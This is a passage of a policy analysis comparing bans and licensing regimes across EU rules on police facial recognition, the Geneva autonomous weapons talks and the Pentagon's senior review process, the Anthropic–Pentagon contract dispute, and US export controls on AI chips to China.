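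Article 5 is a ban for purposes outside the list, such as catching shoplifters, because no authority can permit them. For the listed purposes, it lets a country create a licensing regime with case-by-case approval. This arrangement resembles the German repressive ban with reserved exemption, in which lawmakers expect the activity to stay forbidden most of the time.

### National security, recorded footage and crime prediction

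The procedure does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. The Act excludes these systems from its scope, so it requires no approval, registration or report for them. A Parliament source told Investigate Europe that the fight over the exclusion "was one of the toughest and we lost it". Spain's October note had suggested softer wording, closer to the EU treaties.

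Investigate Europe concludes that police with national security concerns could now freely scan the faces of demonstrators. The word "exclusively" in the Act makes that less certain, because a force that also used the system to look for ordinary suspects would be subject to the Act's rules. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also points to rulings in 2020 and 2022 in which the EU's highest court interpreted the national security exception very narrowly. But someone would have to challenge the use in court, and few people would be in a position to challenge a secret operation.

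The rules for searching recorded footage are much weaker than those for live searches. Parliament wanted police to get a judge's approval for these searches and to link each one to a specific serious offence. Under the adopted text, police can search for a known suspect in connection with any criminal offence, and they have up to 48 hours to request approval from a court or an administrative authority. They need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption covers searches that use a picture of an unknown person committing a crime, for which Laperruque would require a warrant.

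European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, argues in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that such police searches would in practice be illegal in a country until it updated its own laws. These rules were due to apply from about mid-2026, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The postponement probably covers the 48-hour rule.

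Parliament's proposed ban on crime prediction was narrowed differently. It would have covered software that assesses how likely a person or group is to offend or reoffend, or that predicts criminal or administrative offences. Spain, which chaired the talks, was one of only two member states that admitted to using predictive policing, according to Investigate Europe. Its ambassador called the technology an important tool, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also opposed a complete ban.

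The final ban applies only to software that predicts, "based solely on" profiling or personality traits, whether an individual will commit a crime. It does not apply to software that helps a person assess a suspect's involvement in a crime when verifiable facts already point to it. The ban prohibits a program that rates teenagers as future criminals from their personalities alone, but not one that forecasts burglaries street by street, because that program does not assess individuals. The rule is less clear when software combines a personal profile with other evidence, because police could argue that the prediction is not based "solely" on the profile. Lawmakers weakened this prohibition by redefining what it covers, and no authority has to approve the uses they left out.

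### National laws and first uses

Hungary was the first test of the ban. In March 2025, weeks after the ban took effect, the country passed a law allowing facial recognition to monitor Pride events. EDRi argued in its *Legal analysis* that Hungary's new laws violated the ban on live identification. Attending a Pride march is not among the 16 crimes. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that 31 organisations highlighted the Hungarian law in an open letter to the Commission. According to the article, the Commission's slow response had made other governments more hesitant to implement the Act.

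Sweden followed the Article 5 procedure more closely. The government proposed a law on live recognition as part of its response to gang violence, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden proposes law on live facial recognition to curb gang violence*. Parliament approved it in May 2026, and it took effect on July 1. The Swedish parliament's summary, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, lists purposes close to those in Article 5, including finding kidnapping victims and people suspected of serious crimes. Members of the Left, Centre and Green parties filed reservations to the committee's report.

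The Riksdag committee's report explains that a Swedish prosecutor can approve a search in place of a court. Since prosecutors want the investigation to succeed, it is debatable whether they are as independent as Article 5 requires. The Swedish law goes further than Article 5 in one respect, by providing for people to be notified afterwards. The law, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), makes exceptions, for example when the person's identity is unknown. If secrecy has prevented notification for 18 months, the authorities make a final decision and may never tell the person. In August, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Gräsberg, 2026) reported that police would be using the technology in Malmö that autumn.

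On June 10, 2026, the Italian government gave preliminary approval to a decree on police use of AI, according to Jones Day's *Italy's AI Compliance Push Enters a New Phase* (2026). The government planned to use facial recognition in stadiums, at major events and in preventive policing. Interior minister Matteo Piantedosi said there was "no generalised Big Brother", as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. In July, a Commission spokesperson responded by reminding Italy that the AI Act allows only strictly limited exceptions (Magenta, 2026).

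The final Italian decree allows live identification only in exceptional cases, for short periods and with a judge's prior approval, according to *Italian AI Act decrees*, a summary by the company noze. Under the July text, as Il Sole 24 Ore described it, police would use live searches to address threats such as terrorism and to find missing people and victims, but would look for suspects in recorded footage after a crime. If the final decree keeps that division, Italy has used only part of what Article 5 allows, and police would rely most on searches of recorded footage, which have weaker safeguards. McConvey (2026) reported on October 1, in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, that deployment had begun.

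Germany was close to joining them. In July 2026 the Bundestag, the lower house, voted to let the federal police use live recognition in certain emergencies, but too few members were present for the vote to be final. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reported that the house would have to confirm the result after its summer recess before the bill could go to the Federal Council, which represents the German states.

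### A ban or a legal basis?

Supporters of the Act describe Article 5 as a general prohibition. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts "three narrow exceptions" to it. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 are also strict. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, police may not use live recognition to identify a shoplifter or deploy it in a broad, untargeted way. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a prohibited use in which police put mobile face recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people.

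Critics think the exceptions matter more than the prohibition, because they let governments authorise a practice for which police had little clear legal basis. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog warns that Article 5 may legitimise live searches for people who are not formally suspects but whom police have merely "targeted", a word it calls vague. The analysis also notes that EU data protection law already had a special provision on police use of biometric data. Many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had copied it without writing detailed rules of their own. In those countries, an enabling law under Article 5 could be the first to explicitly permit live recognition.

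The disagreement depends largely on what police would have done without the Act. Article 5 restricts them if they would have used live recognition under general policing laws. But if doubts about its legality would have held them back, the Act has given their governments a model for permitting it. Sweden cited gang violence as the reason for its law, which suggests that pressure for live recognition would have existed without the Act. But a government that copies the list in Article 5 can tell its opponents that the EU has already accepted those uses, which would have been impossible under Parliament's version.

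The critics' description overstates the law, because the Act leaves the ban complete until a national parliament or government acts. Opponents of live recognition can still preserve the ban by blocking an enabling law, and EDRi points out that countries may also extend it to private companies. The critics' view has held up better as a forecast. Within two years of the ban taking effect, Sweden and Italy had adopted enabling rules and Germany was preparing to. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* describes a growing number of European states doing the same.

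How narrow the exceptions are in practice will depend on how often courts and other authorities refuse requests. Article 5 requires national authorities to report the number of requests and their results to the Commission each year, and the Commission must publish the combined figures. Unlike the New Orleans reports, these will come from supervisory authorities rather than the police, but the authorities will know only about searches the police disclose to them.

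## Autonomous weapons: the Geneva talks and the Pentagon's approval process

The AI Act, Europe's main AI law, excludes military systems. Governments have mostly discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where campaigners have asked since 2013 for a treaty banning them. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action once somebody activates them. In November 2026, the talks produced a plan to write an instrument by 2028, but the instrument may not be legally binding. The United States requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. This rule is a licensing regime, but it predates the talks and did not replace a ban.

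### From a pre-emptive ban to a two-part text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons and has banned blinding lasers since the 1990s. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, before armies use the weapons widely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

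A complete ban would cover some weapons already in service, because they fit the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Many warships also carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and few navies would give these up, since a sailor would often react too slowly.

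Many governments therefore turned to prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended a version of this approach in 2021. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, as well as any designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, where and for how long they operate, and how humans supervise them. The proposal would ban a drone that hunts for soldiers but allow a ship's missile defence gun within those limits.

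Under the second part of this approach, each government would apply the rules to its own forces. This would not create an international licensing regime, because no outside authority would approve a weapon before a country used it.

The experts' draft text would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. The phrase combines the language of campaigners, who want "meaningful human control", with that of the Pentagon, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can make many of those decisions before launch. American diplomats have defended the vagueness of "appropriate", arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.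 If "context-appropriate" is equally flexible, two countries could sign the text and field very different weapons.

### Humanitarian and military arguments

Part of the humanitarian case for a ban rests on the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Supporters of a ban doubt that software can make these judgments reliably. They also ask who would be responsible when it fails.

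Just Security describes a case in which responsibility would be unclear. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive, so the swarm searches the area for individual tanks. If it then carries out an unlawful strike, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation is responsible.

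Others object on moral grounds that would still apply if better software kept these weapons from ever hitting a civilian. US Representative Don Beyer argued that people should never let a machine decide by itself to kill someone, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

The American government made its own humanitarian argument in a 2018 paper, which was that automated targeting can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately, with fewer civilian casualties. This may well be true of some weapons, such as a missile that corrects its course towards a target a person has chosen. It is harder to show for a weapon that chooses its own target, because the results depend on what the weapon encounters after launch.

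The military case for autonomous weapons is mainly about communications. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Nearly all of them need a continuous link to an operator. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. A single small attack drone also typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. A drone that could find and attack targets by itself would be much harder to jam and would need fewer operators.

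CSIS also warns that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement. But the evidence of Russia's progress is less clear than the warning suggests. The same paper states in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements concern drones such as the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 and which can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. In an earlier case, a 2021 United Nations report suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to their operators, but the manufacturer disputes that they were acting autonomously.

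The strongest military argument is for drones that can finish an attack on a vehicle or a radar after losing their communications link, while the strongest humanitarian argument is against weapons that select people as targets. The two-part approach tries to make use of this difference. However, the software that recognises a tank is similar to the software that recognises a soldier, and an inspector could not tell which one a drone carries by looking at the outside.

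### The November 2026 conference

The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC asked for binding rules within a year.

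The convention works by consensus, so a single country can stop a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the other delegations had to continue informally. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, draws these details from reports by Politico and NPR. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

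Even Europe's larger countries did not agree on what to ask for. France suggested a "hybrid document" with some binding parts and some optional ones, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol to the convention.

Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and the government experts are due to present their work in 2028. The decision does not require the instrument to be binding, so it could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

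Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others might view it less favourably. Her view has some merit, because the experts' previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, whereas the new one is to produce the instrument itself. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark pointed out that countries had agreed to talk for a 14th year while the weapons were causing harm.

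The consensus rule explains much of this result. Without consensus, every country can keep building autonomous weapons, so opponents of a treaty can wait, and supporters must offer them something or accept a weaker text. Austria and Brazil had no leverage over Russia comparable to what the European Parliament had over national governments when they negotiated over live facial recognition. Those governments wanted an AI Act and could not pass one without Parliament.

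Activists noted that most countries favour a treaty, so supporters could leave the convention and write one among themselves. Its text could be much stronger, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the leading developers of these weapons probably would not join.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as attacks caused by software errors or hacking. American policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, though news reports have sometimes described the directive as a ban.

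The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies some requirements to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions about force, and the weapons must go through realistic testing. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they are put into operational use.

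Four kinds of weapon are exceptions to this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises and can stop them;
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with the same supervision;
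- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a radio jammer might.

The second and third exceptions apply only when the weapon's targets are objects, such as missiles or drones. The military therefore needs senior approval for a weapon that selects and attacks people without an operator choosing them. The ICRC would ban this kind of weapon altogether.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. A mine explodes without anyone choosing the victim, so the directive does not regulate every weapon that acts without a human decision.

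Suppose the army wants a drone that flies to a valley and attacks any tank of a certain model. Under the directive, a tank model is too general to count as a "specific target group", so the drone would be selecting its own targets and would need senior review. If an operator instead picks out a particular formation of tanks on a screen and the drone homes in on them, the weapon is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review. A drone designed to do both needs the review.

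The scattered tank formation that Just Security describes falls between these cases. The operator selected a specific group, but the directive is unclear about whether tanks that have left the group still count as part of it. A weapon's classification also depends on how the military intends to use it, not only on what it can do. The defence company Anduril makes Altius drones, which could plausibly operate autonomously, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. Under that procedure, the drones are semi-autonomous in practice, although a change of policy and software might be enough to make them autonomous.

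When a weapon does need review, the officials check the design first and the finished system later.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
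| Human judgment | The design includes the capabilities that people need to exercise it | The equipment, training and doctrine demonstrably allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the system, including against enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
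| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

All three officials must approve a weapon at each stage before the military may develop or field it. A single refusal therefore blocks the weapon, whereas in Geneva it leaves every weapon legal. The weakness of the Pentagon's process is that the reviewers belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, and two of the under secretaries are also responsible for developing and buying weapons. The police supervisors who approve facial recognition searches in New Orleans are also insiders, though they have less expertise and authority than the Pentagon's reviewers.

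The process also starts fairly late. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design review, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The military can therefore build and try out an early prototype without senior approval. Approval does not expire, but the military must apply again if it substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment. This requirement matters for AI systems because developers can update them much more often than they can redesign a missile.

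The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any official who takes part in the review can request a waiver, and the directive doesn't define urgency or set an end date for waivers. By contrast, police who use live recognition under the AI Act's urgent procedure must at least request approval within 24 hours. A law for the 2026 fiscal year adds some outside scrutiny by requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

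### A review with no public record

In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created the process, American officials said that no weapon had yet required senior review. The requirement may have discouraged the military services from proposing weapons that would need review. The exceptions, which include semi-autonomous missiles and drones as well as most defensive systems, may also have covered everything the services wanted. The technology was also less mature then. Any of these could explain why no weapon had required review, so the officials' statement is poor evidence that the process restrained anyone.

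The public has learned little since. When DefenseScoop (2023), a defence news site, asked about the process after the Pentagon updated the directive, a spokesperson declined to discuss reviews of any particular weapon. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not.

A law for the 2025 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees in Congress a comprehensive report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress should therefore know more than the public, which still cannot tell how often the officials have approved a weapon, refused one or used the waiver. Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons than for police searches, because an enemy could use the information, but it prevents anyone outside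 the government from judging whether the licensing regime is strict.

### The order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), aims to speed up military use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not specify how the Pentagon should change the senior review, so the new text could be stricter or looser.

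The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision of the 2023 text. An existing law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain its reasons.

In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what the Pentagon would do to offset any change that shortened testing or limited human judgment. A weapon that misidentifies its target can kill the soldiers using it, so there is a military argument for careful review as well as a humanitarian one.

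Some advocates of faster adoption of autonomy would broaden the directive. CSIS proposes that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Officials now tend to apply the definition to the drone or munition that carries out the attack. Just Security raises a similar problem with AI agents that analyse data and propose courses of action to commanders, since it is not clear where they fit. If an AI system chooses a hundred targets and an operator approves each in a few seconds, every missile may count as semi-autonomous, even though the software has made most of the decisions.

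The Pentagon is meanwhile building an organisation to use more of these weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. Its commander will presumably want quick approvals, and will answer to the same secretary as the officials who grant them.

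### Congress and the senior review

The president could order a revision so easily because the directive is internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the existing review process into law.

The committee's text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record its target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes a committee summary that also mentions "prohibited uses",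 and the text would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on June 2 that would have barred the Pentagon from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The committee instead largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which its Republican majority accepted. Its draft endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. No ban was in force for legislators to weaken. They considered a proposed ban and an existing licensing regime in the same month and chose the licensing regime.

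According to the Small Wars Journal (2026), the provision is an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would effectively override Trump's June order by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This probably overstates its effect. Putting the review into law would stop the Pentagon from abolishing it, but the directive already lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets. Supervision requirements would restrict how those weapons work without requiring a person to approve each attack.

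How well the new rules would work also depends on the office that tests weapons. The Senate text would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work as expected against an adapting enemy. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, and Congress was still considering it in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House version would require guidelines for AI systems that recommend targets to commanders or otherwise "materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In July, Beyer and Representative Tom Barrett introduced a separate bipartisan bill to put human oversight requirements into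 federal law.

Critics of these proposals have focused on waivers. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, that Congress should have to vote to allow a system, rather than let the president waive the rules. Virginia's 2021 facial recognition law worked similarly, in that only the legislature could authorise police use. Requiring a vote would make the default ban much stronger, since a busy Congress would often not vote at all. It would also be slow in a war, and Congress could still reverse its position, as Virginia's legislature did within a year.

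### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

While Congress debated these rules, the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits the company had set on the use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's Pentagon contract had safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In early 2026, it asked Anthropic to remove the safeguards from the contract, and the company refused, according to the Arms Control Association.

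Tensions between Anthropic and the Pentagon had grown after the military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating the company a supply chain risk and signing a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions against a prominent American technology company unprecedented. The dispute led to a legal battle.

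Anthropic's safeguards were closer to a ban than anything in Directive 3000.09. Its terms gave no official the power to approve using Claude in a fully autonomous weapon, while the directive allows senior officials to approve such weapons or waive the review. But the terms covered only Anthropic's product, so the Pentagon could switch suppliers and build the same weapon with another company's model.

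There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. A company that can switch off a system soldiers depend on in combat, or forbid its use for certain missions, has power over military operations without answering to voters. CSIS argues on similar grounds that the government should own the software that coordinates its weapons, which would protect it from "CEO-level decisions". The June order requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval.

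The Pentagon could not change Anthropic's terms by itself, as it can with the directive. "Any lawful use" is also a weak restriction where the law does not prohibit the weapons. A supplier that accepts that standard has to rely on the Pentagon's review. It may never see the review's decisions, and the president has ordered the Pentagon to revise the review.

The June order extended the Pentagon's approach to other companies. To the extent the law permits, it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Agencies may keep such a contract if national security requires it, but they need a waiver, which lasts at most one year and must be reported to the White House within 30 days. These limits are stricter than those in Directive 3000.09, which sets no maximum length for a waiver of the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Nguyen and Horowitz,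 of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that many saw the contract rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Michael Horowitz previously directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review under the directive.

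## American controls on AI chip sales to China

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips, many of the best of which are designed by Nvidia, an American company. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to China. Officials at first planned to refuse most applications, but later approved some. In 2026, the government kept the licence requirement and added a 25 percent charge on sales of certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and a rival chip from AMD.

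### The October 2022 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule mainly on military grounds. It argued that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its citizens. It added that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which products would end up in weapons.

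The bureau said it would review most applications under a presumption of denial. Some lawyers describe this policy as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the rule had two conditions because its drafters assumed that AI capability depends on both the power of each chip and the ability to network large numbers of them.

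### Chips designed to fit the thresholds

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the requirement by keeping the processing power and slowing the connections. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 6,400. It would need a licence if it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, but not at 590.

Nvidia legally developed the A800 and H800 for China in this way. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Bureau of Industry and Security came to believe that such chips could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection speed condition and added a second threshold based on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least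 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. The bureau said the density threshold was "designed to preempt future workarounds". According to Export Compliance Daily, this meant stopping buyers from using many smaller chips to match a restricted one.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to comply. The bank MUFG (2025) puts its score at about 2,400. At that score, a chip stays under the density limit if its processing circuits cover more than about 405 square millimetres (2,400 divided by 5.92). Nvidia could therefore sell a large chip without the licence that a compact chip with the same score would have needed. The H20 also had slightly more memory than the restricted H100, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. Precise thresholds make a rule easy to follow, but designers can also use them to work out exactly how much a legal chip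 can do.

### The H20: a licence requirement, then a 15 percent share

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, as Nvidia (2025) reported in its quarterly results. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection bandwidth. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14, it added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future", according to a securities filing by Nvidia.

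Legally, the Trump administration had only required Nvidia to obtain a licence to sell the H20 in China, but Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) reported that it had "barred" the sales. Nvidia also treated the market as largely lost in its accounts, taking a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter.

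In August, President Donald Trump offered to allow sales in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds, and the government granted licences to sell to certain Chinese customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies wanting to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but published no regulation requiring it. The company warned investors that any such request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

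The government's 15 percent share of H20 sales turned out to be worth little. Fortune reported that month that Nvidia had estimated it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, which would have made the share worth $300 million to $750 million. By its annual report in February 2026, Nvidia had earned only about $60 million under the H20 licences, so the government's share would be about $9 million, if it collected anything.

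### The H200: case-by-case review and a 25 percent tariff

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to China if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The licensing half of the arrangement took effect on January 15, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence for the H200. What changed was how officials would review the application, which moved from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case decision for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth. To qualify, an exporter must certify, among other things, that:

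- exports will not delay orders from American customers or divert manufacturing capacity from them;
- the total processing power of the chips sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received of the same product;
- the chips are not for military use, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from each shipment.

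If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, China could receive up to 200,000. The bureau kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips and for shipments to China from third countries.

The restriction on third countries helps explain how the government could collect its 25 percent. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, but to get case-by-case review, Nvidia must bring the chips to the United States for testing and export them from there. On January 14, the day before the new policy took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of these chips, with exemptions for most uses inside the United States. Nvidia therefore pays the tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China.

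A direct charge would have faced two legal obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the tariff is "the price of accessing the licensing channel" and does indirectly what Congress prohibited. Defenders can reply that the tariff may encourage domestic production, since Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. The Congressional Research Service considers the tariff's legality debatable and found no court decision interpreting the fee prohibition. The exemptions seem to support the critics, because a tariff that spares nearly every domestic buyer does little to reduce imports.

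The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, whatever their effect on security. Richard Epstein's complaint that the power to permit invites abuse applies more to this arrangement than to most permits.

The policy change took six pages in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The 2018 act exempts such rules from the usual notice and public comment, and the change took effect the day it was published. The bureau could turn a near-ban into an ordinary licensing regime by changing its own review policy, whereas Virginia's legislature had to pass a new statute to loosen its near-ban on police facial recognition.

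The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. The presumption had therefore worked partly by discouraging applications, so a count of refusals would have understated its effect.

American permission to sell did not guarantee Chinese demand, and few sales followed. In February 2026, the government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of H200s to specific customers, but the company had earned nothing from them by the time of its annual report. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks had already said China was "rejecting" the chip. In May, Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no revenue from data centre computing chips in China. Its November forecast also included none, according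 to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### What Nvidia, officials and Congress wanted

Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, including a modified version of its newer Blackwell chips. It argued that further controls would stifle competition and could weaken American competitiveness, NBC Miami reported. Kress told investors that American AI technology could become the world's standard if the company could compete globally, according to Capital Brief. Nvidia fits Olson's theory well because it lost billions of dollars to the controls, and so had reason to fight them even if nobody else helped.

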